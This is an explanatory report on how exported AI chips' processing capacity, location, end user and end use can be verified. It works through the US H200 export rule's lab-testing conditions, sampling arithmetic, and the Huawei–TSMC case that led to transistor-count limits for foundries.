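# Verifying the capacity and end use of exported AI chips

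## What verifying a chip export means

An AI chip is an integrated circuit that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones. A firm that wants to ship them to certain countries, especially China, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Verification means finding out whether the people who sell, buy and use the chips have followed the rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines it as obtaining information that settles, "with a high degree of confidence", whether a violation has happened.

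Verifying a chip export means confirming how powerful the chip is, where it is, who uses it and what for. This report uses nine cases to examine which of these facts independent testing and inspection can confirm. The first four cover laboratory tests on chips before they leave the United States, checks at the factory, and what officials found when they visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s and AI servers in the 2020s. The next three are newer approaches: timing a chip's signals to work out where it is, approving data centres in advance and paying private auditors to watch them, and controlling rented computing power. The last two, nuclear safeguards and the monitoring of Iraq after 1991, come from arms control.

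### Why chips, and who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the current controls in October 2022 and widened them a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that advanced chips help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly because AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. It added that China wants these models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

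Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for controlling computing power rather than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, a government can keep chips from a buyer, and operations per second can be counted. Ansari also points out that the controls work only if somebody can check the end user and end use after the sale and can spot chips moving through third countries, and that the controls themselves provide no means of doing either.

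Whether a chip needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The main list of destinations that require a licence is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the requirement has also covered two wider country groups (D:1 and D:4) since 19 November 2026, along with five countries that BIS named because of diversion risks: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

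An exporter that needs a licence may not get one. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each one under "case-by-case review". Once a chip is abroad, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another can also require a separate licence, as can transferring it to a new holder inside the same country. Diversion means moving an item to a place, user or use that its licence or the rules do not allow.

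### From designer to data centre

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has other companies make them. A contract manufacturer etches the circuits into silicon, and either that manufacturer or a packaging company joins the finished chip to its memory. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then mount the chips in servers. One common server design holds eight chips.

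Some customers buy from NVIDIA directly and some from a server builder, as Avellar and Grunewald describe, while others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor. There are few large distributors, mainly Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. Resellers are far more numerous, mostly smaller, and spread across the world. A chip may be sold four times between NVIDIA and the data centre that uses it.

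NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them. BIS interprets that word fairly strictly. An exporter must ask questions when it sees a red flag, such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business, and it may not "self-blind" by steering its sales staff away from the subject. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates, so the paper trail can be much weaker by the fourth sale than at the first.

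### Four claims

Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into location, end user and end use. Capacity should be a fourth category, because it determines whether the controls apply to a chip.

Capacity means how much computing a chip, or a group of chips, can do. The evidence for it is a specification and a test in which someone runs software that exercises the chip. The tester needs the chip and some expertise, but does not need to trust the buyer or even know who the buyer is. Because capacity is a property of the chip itself, a sound test result remains valid wherever the chip is shipped, unless somebody later alters the chip or its control software.

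Location is also a physical fact, but it can change. An inspector can read a serial number in a server rack or, better, get a cryptographic reply from the working chip itself. Shipping papers and warehouse logs are weaker evidence because people can forge them. Any of these methods can show only where the chip was at the time of the check, since a server can be packed up and moved within days.

Verifiers identify the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the chip or its computing power, from company registers, shareholdings and lists of directors, because no instrument can detect who that is. They compare these records with government blacklists such as the Entity List, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. US rules treat a company as restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent,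 are in a Country Group D:5 country, wherever its data centre is. A chip can therefore be at its licensed location and still have an unauthorised end user. Possession no longer reliably identifies the end user either. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, describes how cloud computing lets customers use advanced American chips through data centres in third countries without ever holding one.

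End use, the purpose for which someone uses the chip, is the hardest of the four to verify. Forbidden end uses include military intelligence work and the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A chip can run a hospital's imaging software in the morning and a weapons simulation at night without changing location or owner, and a performance test the next day would not show the difference. A verifier therefore needs a record of how people used the chip over time, which the user or the cloud provider usually keeps.

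Even a good record may answer a different question. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate the total computing each customer has received, and report it to BIS or to accredited auditors:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 NVIDIA H200s, each with a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The total is roughly 10^24 operations. This total is useful if the rules cap how much computing a customer may have, but it doesn't show whether the customer used the chips for a translation model or a weapons project. A small total isn't reassuring either, because according to the same paper, some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

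The pattern of a chip's activity can reveal its purpose to a limited extent. Ansari reports classifiers that distinguished AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic, but in settings where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work. Power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they raise false alarms. These signals can help identify AI training, but they cannot show whether a training run is civilian or military.

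Avellar and Grunewald's ratings show the same pattern. They rate on-site inspection and signal timing, which both check location, as highly effective, and give checks on end users a medium rating. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, because a front company with a plausible business would defeat it. The ratings are their judgement and have not been tested empirically, so they are of some use as a ranking but little use as measurements.

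### Putting a number on capacity

US rules express a chip's power as its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies (the larger bit length if the two differ). Multiplying by the bit length puts low-precision and high-precision arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches the main control threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16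 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. If it has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

The H200 shows how the sum works, and where one can slip. On its product page NVIDIA lists a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard version. A footnote in the data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks that figure "With sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut: if half the numbers in a model are zeros in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), an explanation from another chip maker, treats the "dense" figure, without the shortcut, as the true performance of the hardware, and notes that sparsity tends to cost a model some accuracy. BIS likewise counts dense operations only. So one halves the advertised number:

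3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, because the H200 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific simulation uses, the listed 67 trillion operations would give only 4,288, but the higher value counts. The H200's TPP is therefore about 3.3 times the threshold. Omitting the halving step would give a TPP of 31,664.

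BIS calculates a chip's performance from documented figures, assuming that its theoretical maximum equals the highest figure the manufacturer claims, so a tester must check whether the actual chip matches that claim. Real programs seldom reach the theoretical maximum, so a slow test result does not by itself prove that the chip is weaker than claimed.

TPP also doesn't account for memory size or speed, so even a perfectly verified TPP establishes only part of a chip's capability. The H200 has the same peak performance as its predecessor, the H100, and so the same TPP, but NVIDIA advertises it as 1.9 times as fast at running one well-known language model, thanks to larger and faster memory.

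### How much a sample can prove

Testing every chip is rarely practical, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on H200 exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), lets a laboratory test a representative sample of its own choosing. Basic probability is enough to calculate how much a clean sample proves.

Say that a share p of the items is bad, whether that means too powerful, missing or fake. An inspector draws one at random. It is bad with probability p, and if it is bad the test catches it with probability s. One draw therefore exposes a violation with probability sp and exposes nothing with probability 1 − sp. For n draws, the chance that every one of them exposes nothing is (1 − sp)^n. The detection probability, the chance that a check finds a violation of a given size if there is one, is what remains:

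detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − sp)^n

The formula is approximate because it treats the draws as independent, as if the inspector put each item back before drawing the next. The error is small when the sample is a small fraction of the total.

If 1% of the items are bad, 300 draws with a test that never misses (n = 300, s = 1) give a detection probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are bad, the probability falls to about 26%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 draws. If 1% are bad but the test catches only half of the bad items drawn (s = 0.5), 300 draws give a probability of 78%. If s = 0, the probability is zero for any n.

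The likely share of bad chips, p, depends on the kind of cheating. If a manufacturer has misdescribed a whole model, nearly every chip is bad and a few untampered tests will show it. Diversion can involve a much smaller share. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, enough to fill a dozen servers, and 300 random checks would probably miss them all.

The draws also have to be random, which is harder in the field than in a laboratory. An inspector who reads 300 serial numbers in three data centres has not made 300 independent draws, because chips tend to be diverted a whole rack or building at a time. If one data centre in a hundred has sold off its stock, an inspector who visits three at random will find it about 3% of the time, however many serial numbers they read at each. Undeclared chips are not on the list, so sampling from it cannot find them.

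The most important factor is s, which depends on both the test and the violation it is meant to detect. Reading labels will catch a missing server but not a dummy with a copied label. Prosecutors allege that visitors saw such dummies in a 2026 case against three men affiliated with Super Micro. A laboratory could measure every chip in a shipment without error, but that test could still have an s of zero against a buyer who plans to give the chips to a weapons institute.

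## Laboratory testing before export: the January 2026 rule on H200 chips

The H200's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold, so until recently BIS would almost certainly have refused an application to ship one to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips. A BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 carried this out by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. One condition is that an independent laboratory tests the chips before they leave the United States.

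### The terms

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). DRAM is the chip's working memory, and the bandwidth is how fast data can move between that memory and the processor. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, according to 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, and is about a quarter below both limits. The other chip that BIS names, the MI325X from NVIDIA's competitor AMD, is much closer to the TPP limit. Its published peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of about 20,900.

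The easier review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues, 2026) notes that re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China remain under the old policy. The old policy also applies to sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia.

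The rule also limits the total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If US customers have received 1,000,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive 500,000, which is a third of the combined total. The cap is therefore stricter than keeping at least half of the supply for the US market, which is how the law firm Morgan Lewis describes it in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Morgan Lewis adds that exporters may count in units or in performance, which give the same answer for a single model because every chip has the same TPP. The cap also excludes any chip made only for the Chinese market, because none have been shipped to US customers.

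Finally, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for the United States.

### The lab and its certificate

A third-party testing lab must review every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the lab to be headquartered in the United States, to do the testing on US customs territory, and not to be controlled by any company based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The lab may not own part of any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. It must also have enough expertise to confirm the exporter's technical claims.

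The exporter chooses a lab that meets the criteria and gives BIS its name and address. BIS does not accredit labs in advance, but it can revoke a lab's qualification at any time and for any reason. If it does, every exporter that uses the lab loses case-by-case review until it finds another. Because exporters choose the labs, a lab has a commercial reason to keep them happy even though it has no stake in the chips.

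The lab tests a sample of each batch and certifies that the licence application describes the chips' capabilities accurately. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS before shipping. The rule doesn't specify a test method, sample size or margin of error. It also doesn't require the lab to seal the batch or record serial numbers, so the certificate alone cannot show that the shipped chips came from the batch the lab sampled.

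The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as verifying a chip's "performance and security". But the quantities the rule lists for the lab all concern performance.

### What a lab can measure

The list has four quantities: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips and the host computer) and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have legal limits. The other two only have to match what the exporter declared. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the lab does not have to confirm it.

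One way to check TPP is to count the chip's parts. The H200's published peak assumes 132 active processing blocks. Each can do 2,048 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second:

132 × 2,048 × 1.83 billion ≈ 494.7 trillion steps per second

2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

A lab can read the number of active blocks and the clock speed from the chip's control software, but NVIDIA writes that software, so the reading is not fully independent.

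The alternative is to give the chip a known amount of work and time it. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and columns takes n³ multiply-accumulate steps, or 2n³ operations. With n = 16,384, that is about 8.8 trillion operations. Suppose an H200 does this in 11 milliseconds:

8.8 trillion ÷ 0.011 = 800 trillion operations per second

800 × 16 = 12,800

This is 81% of the declared TPP, which would be normal for a healthy chip, because a chip at full load tends to reach its power limit and slow down, and moving data also takes time. The tester also has to check that the chip is doing all the multiplications, because the sparsity shortcut could nearly double its apparent speed.

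To measure memory bandwidth, the lab can time the copying of a block of data too large to fit in the processor's small, fast internal memory. Copying 40 gigabytes moves 80 in total, because the chip reads 40 and writes 40. If that takes 18 milliseconds, the bandwidth is 80 ÷ 0.018, or about 4,400 GB/s, a little under the H200's listed figure.

Interconnect bandwidth is harder to measure, because BIS counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections. NVIDIA lists 900 GB/s for the H200's links to other NVIDIA chips and 128 GB/s for its link to the host computer. A lab testing one chip alone could measure only the 128 GB/s link, so it needs to wire several chips together as in a server and keep every link busy at once.

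Memory capacity is the simplest property to test. The lab writes a different value to every address and reads them all back. If the lab reused values, a chip that reported more memory than it had could map two addresses to the same physical location and still pass.

### Why a slow result proves little

The lab has to confirm that each figure is "at or below" the one in the application. That is a claim about the most the chip can ever do, whereas a speed test measures what it did on one occasion. Let c be the chip's true maximum, d the declared maximum and m the measured result. Leaving aside measurement error, a test cannot make a chip exceed its own maximum, so m ≤ c. This has two consequences:

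- If m > d, then c > d, and the declaration is false.
- If m ≤ d, then c could still be above or below d.

A single chip that runs faster than the exporter claims disproves the claim. Testing more chips can't confirm it, even if they all run slowly enough, because every chip could have the same hidden capacity.

Large chips commonly have hidden capacity. Almost all of them come out of the factory with some faulty parts, so designers include spares and the manufacturer disables whatever it doesn't need. It can do this by blowing microscopic fuses in the silicon, which is meant to be permanent, or through firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and firmware can be changed later. Many chips accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This stops customers from altering the firmware, but the manufacturer or a thief with the signing key still can.

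Disabled processing units could matter for a chip near the limit, such as the MI325X. Its silicon has 320 units, of which 304 are active. At the same clock speed, all 320 would give a TPP of about 22,000, which is over the limit. Some of the disabled units are probably faulty, and there is no public evidence that anyone can turn them back on. But timing the chip in a lab would not show whether someone could.

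People have lifted manufacturers' limits on consumer hardware several times. Around 2010, PC owners found that changing a motherboard setting could re-enable cores AMD had disabled in some processors. Owners of certain AMD graphics cards sold with 4 gigabytes of memory unlocked another 4 by replacing the firmware. In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one model. By the following year, outside programmers had worked around the limit more generally. None of these products was a data-centre AI chip, but all would have passed a speed test on the day of sale.

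This gap is a fairly small worry for the H200, which would need about a third more processing power to reach the limit. NVIDIA also sells the same model in the United States, so a lab could compare the export batch with chips bought on the open market. The gap would matter much more for a chip that a manufacturer had cut down to fit just under a limit. A lab could narrow the gap by examining the silicon, checking how the firmware is protected and reading the design documents, but the rule doesn't require any of these steps.

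### What the exporter only certifies

The remaining conditions depend on documents. The table sorts them by the evidence BIS asks for. "Model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the "recipient" is the Chinese company that takes delivery.

| Condition | Evidence required | Does the lab test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity | Lab certificate for each shipment, based on a sample | Yes |
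| 50% cap and US supply | Exporter's sales and production data | No |
| No military, military-intelligence or weapons end use or end user | Exporter's confirmation | No |
| Customer screening | Recipient's description of its procedures | No |
| Remote users | List of users with links to any of eight places, including China and Russia, supplied by the recipient or another party to the sale | No |
| Model weights | Exporter's assurance, through the recipient if necessary, that a cloud provider will not pass them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | No |
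| Physical security | Exporter's description of the recipient's arrangements | No |

The conditions on who will use the chips, and for what, are all in the untested rows. A lab in the United States could not test these conditions even if BIS asked it to, because the use has not happened yet. Model weights are especially difficult because they are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it without going near the chips.

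BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't describe any. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, objects that BIS has not explained how it could check what Chinese customers tell it, or what it could do if they lied. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) likewise thinks that verifying end use inside China will be very hard. Buyers can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes commercial work hard to distinguish from military work.

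Certification has some force. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned clients about the legal risk of certifying and expected licences to go to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". But on the questions that matter most for end use, the exporter largely passes on what the buyer has said.

Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) have since investigated New Matrix for the New York Times, in an article also published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The Commerce Department had cleared the 17-month-old company to build H200s into servers. Its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by Times of AI, corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners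 to companies linked with Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List since 2024. The New York Times had already found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company.

These findings come from the press, and the US government has not concluded that either company broke the rules. BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. An empty office doesn't prove diversion, but visiting an address is one of the cheapest ways to check an end user, and it raised doubts about two companies that had passed the official review.

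### Why the tests take place in the United States

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for NVIDIA. If NVIDIA shipped the chips straight from Taiwan to China, they would count as exports from abroad and face a presumption of denial, so they have to go to the United States first. The lab tests them there, and the government collects a 25% import tariff on them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains.

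Trump had wanted a 25% share of the sales. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports, so bringing the chips into the country is an attempt to collect that share legally as a tariff. The forum post on the rule calls the method ingenious but "legally dubious".

The lab requirement provides an official reason to route the chips through the United States, but the tests don't need to happen there. A US-owned lab in Taiwan could run the same ones. Testing in the United States makes the lab easier for officials to supervise, but it also brings every chip through American customs, so the requirement is not purely a verification measure.

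### The dispute over the rule

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the rule by saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS also argued that the conditions would stop China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States and protect American customers' supply. NVIDIA responds to the military objection by arguing that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology.

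Critics mostly object to the sale itself. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day before the rule took effect, at which lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that more access to advanced American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and its military. A week later the committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Better lab testing would not answer this objection, because an accurate certificate for an H200 confirms that the buyer is getting a very powerful chip.

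Other critics doubt that officials are enforcing the conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, questioned whether either the Commerce Department or NVIDIA was doing the necessary due diligence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, this pressure weakens the vetting of buyers, which is the part of the process that most needs careful human judgement because instruments can't do it.

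### What happened to the sales

Demand was high at first. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth over $54 billion, by the time BIS issued the rule, according to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026). In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that companies had asked between December 2025 and May 2026 to ship 3.4 million NVIDIA and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

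The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together account for 31% of the approved chips. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. However, these figures are for approvals, and far fewer chips had been delivered. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

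Deliveries were slow because China was restricting imports too. In May, Reuters reported that about ten companies had US approval but none had received chips. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries under China's own licensing system, which required most of each buyer's US-approved allowance to stay outside the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. Beijing wants its companies to rely less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power.

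By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). But NVIDIA reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be roughly 90,000 chips at about $27,000 each, the average price implied by January's orders. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or one of the figures is misleading. In either case, a lab certificate issued months earlier in the United States cannot show who eventually takes chips out of a warehouse in Hong Kong.

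On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. A few days later, the Commerce Department was still citing the January rule as the basis for its H200 licensing. Press accounts of the sales do not name the labs that tested the chips or report any results, so there is little public evidence of how the testing worked.

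## Checking chips at the factory: transistor counts after the Huawei and TSMC case

A laboratory can test an H200 because NVIDIA has already made it and published its specifications. Custom chips are harder to check. A company can design its own processor and pay a foundry (a contract manufacturer such as TSMC) to make it. The foundry must work out whether the chip will be powerful enough to need a licence, often from little more than the customer's description. In October 2024, news broke that TSMC had made silicon for an AI processor sold by Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC had officially stopped supplying four years earlier.

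### A TSMC chip in a Huawei processor

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend AI processors but halted all shipments to the company on 15 September 2020 to comply with new US rules, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Observers therefore attributed the newer Ascend 910B to SMIC, a Chinese foundry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the two generations, noted that the 910B had fewer cores, and described it as SMIC's product.

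A photograph of a chip's layout shows the design but not necessarily who manufactured the chip. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC inside, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024).

In a teardown, analysts remove the package, the housing that protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. They photograph the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, then cut through it and examine the cross-section under an electron microscope. The size of the memory cells and the arrangement of the wiring layers differ between foundries' processes, and a customer cannot easily disguise them. For the original Ascend 910, TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* identified TSMC's process, the memory interfaces and the blocks that do the AI arithmetic,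 and estimated the manufacturing cost.

But a die doesn't carry the name of the customer who ordered it, so that had to come from TSMC's order records. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that TSMC told the US authorities about the chip after TechInsights alerted it. TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order, Reuters' sources said, matched the die in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

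One processor was enough to expose the violation but not to show its scale. A press release from the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026) calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies through it in 2023 and 2024. Notebookcheck gives a figure of nearly three million Ascend chips. Neither explains the basis for its figure. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions" and cited an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

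Huawei probably had most of the dies by the time of the teardown. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analysis of the next model, the 910C, the following August. Notebookcheck reports that the 910C also contained a TSMC die. According to the same report, TSMC said this was the same die as in 2024, not a more recent product. If so, Huawei was using up a stockpile. A matching design is consistent with that, but it doesn't show when TSMC made a particular die.

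### What a foundry can see

heise online's *Surprise*, written soon after the discovery, argued that no company could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was making. There is something in this, because the customer has to hand over a file that describes every layer of the chip. But a foundry can print a circuit accurately without knowing how fast it will run. Engineers could count the processing blocks in the file, much as a lab can with an H200, but they would have to ask the customer for the clock speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that judging performance from a design file is hard, and that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file at all.

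Packaging adds another difficulty because a foundry that ships bare dies may never see the finished product, and a packaging company can put several dies in one package. The Ascend 910, for example, combines a processor die, an input/output die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that most leading AI chips use.

In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag. It later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the performance threshold. For chips below that number, the foundry could rely only on what the customer told it. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

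### The January 2025 rule

BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, and in the same month it added 14 Chinese and two Singaporean entities to the Entity List. The rule covers logic chips (processors rather than memory) made with 16/14-nanometre technology or anything finer, as well as any with the three-dimensional transistors that advanced factories use. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled chip for data centres. The exporter must meet the licence requirements for controlled chips unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

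- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also accepts "authorised" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and are neither located in nor owned from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
- **The foundry's own count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
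- **An approved packager's count.** One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and makes the same attestation. The list includes specialists such as Amkor and ASE, along with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For products without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Ordinary phone and computer chips gain transistors with each generation, so more of them would gradually exceed a fixed limit.

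Authorised designers don't need a transistor count. BIS relies instead on quarterly reports from the foundry, which give the designer's name and address, the controlled or presumed-controlled products it bought and the quantity of each. The foundry must also submit a vetting form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding company or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag.

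### Why count transistors?

A processor can do more arithmetic per second by running faster or by having more arithmetic circuits. Heat keeps the clock speeds of large chips within a fairly narrow range, so much of the difference comes from the number of circuits, and every circuit needs transistors. Transistor count is therefore a rough proxy for capacity. Its advantage over TPP is that a packager can estimate it without switching on the chip or understanding the design:

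transistor count ≈ transistors per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

Transistor density is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, so the figure comes from the foundry's technology and not from the customer. The packager can measure the die's area directly. A typical 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres.

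NVIDIA's A100, an older 7-nanometre chip, shows how cautious the limit is. Its TPP is just under 5,000, barely above the control threshold of 4,800. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so the formula gives:

90 million × 826 ≈ 74 billion

The actual number is about 54 billion, which is still far above 30 billion. The formula overstates the count because real designs don't pack transistors at the maximum density everywhere.

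The test would probably have stopped Sophgo's order too. Huawei has given the area of the original Ascend 910's processor die as 456 square millimetres, which works out to about 41 billion transistors. If the 910B's die is similar in size, the chip would have failed the transistor count whatever speed Sophgo claimed for it.

Counting the whole package also catches customers who split a processor into smaller dies. Suppose a customer orders dies of 200 square millimetres, each with 18 billion transistors by the formula. Each die is well under the limit when the foundry checks it, but a packager that combines two of them counts 36 billion transistors, which is over the limit, and can't sign the attestation. The count covers only a single package, so a buyer can still connect many packages on a circuit board, as AI servers already do.

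### Small chips that are fast enough

An efficiently designed chip can exceed the control threshold while its transistor count stays below the limit. The American company Groq built such a chip using 14-nanometre technology, with about 27 billion transistors and a peak of about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 750 × 8, or 6,000. If an unknown designer ordered a similar chip, a packager could truthfully attest to the transistor count and overcome the presumption, and the check would not reveal that the chip was legally controlled.

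Groq's chip also shows why BIS might accept this risk. It saves space by leaving out circuits and memory that other AI chips have, and it holds so little data that running a large language model takes hundreds of these chips. Still, BIS says only that a product under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, and it has not published the analysis behind that judgement.

Many processors for laptops and network equipment also have more than 30 billion transistors, though they are not AI chips. Their designers have to get onto a trusted list or deal with the licence requirement, so the rule depends heavily on how well BIS chooses whom to trust.

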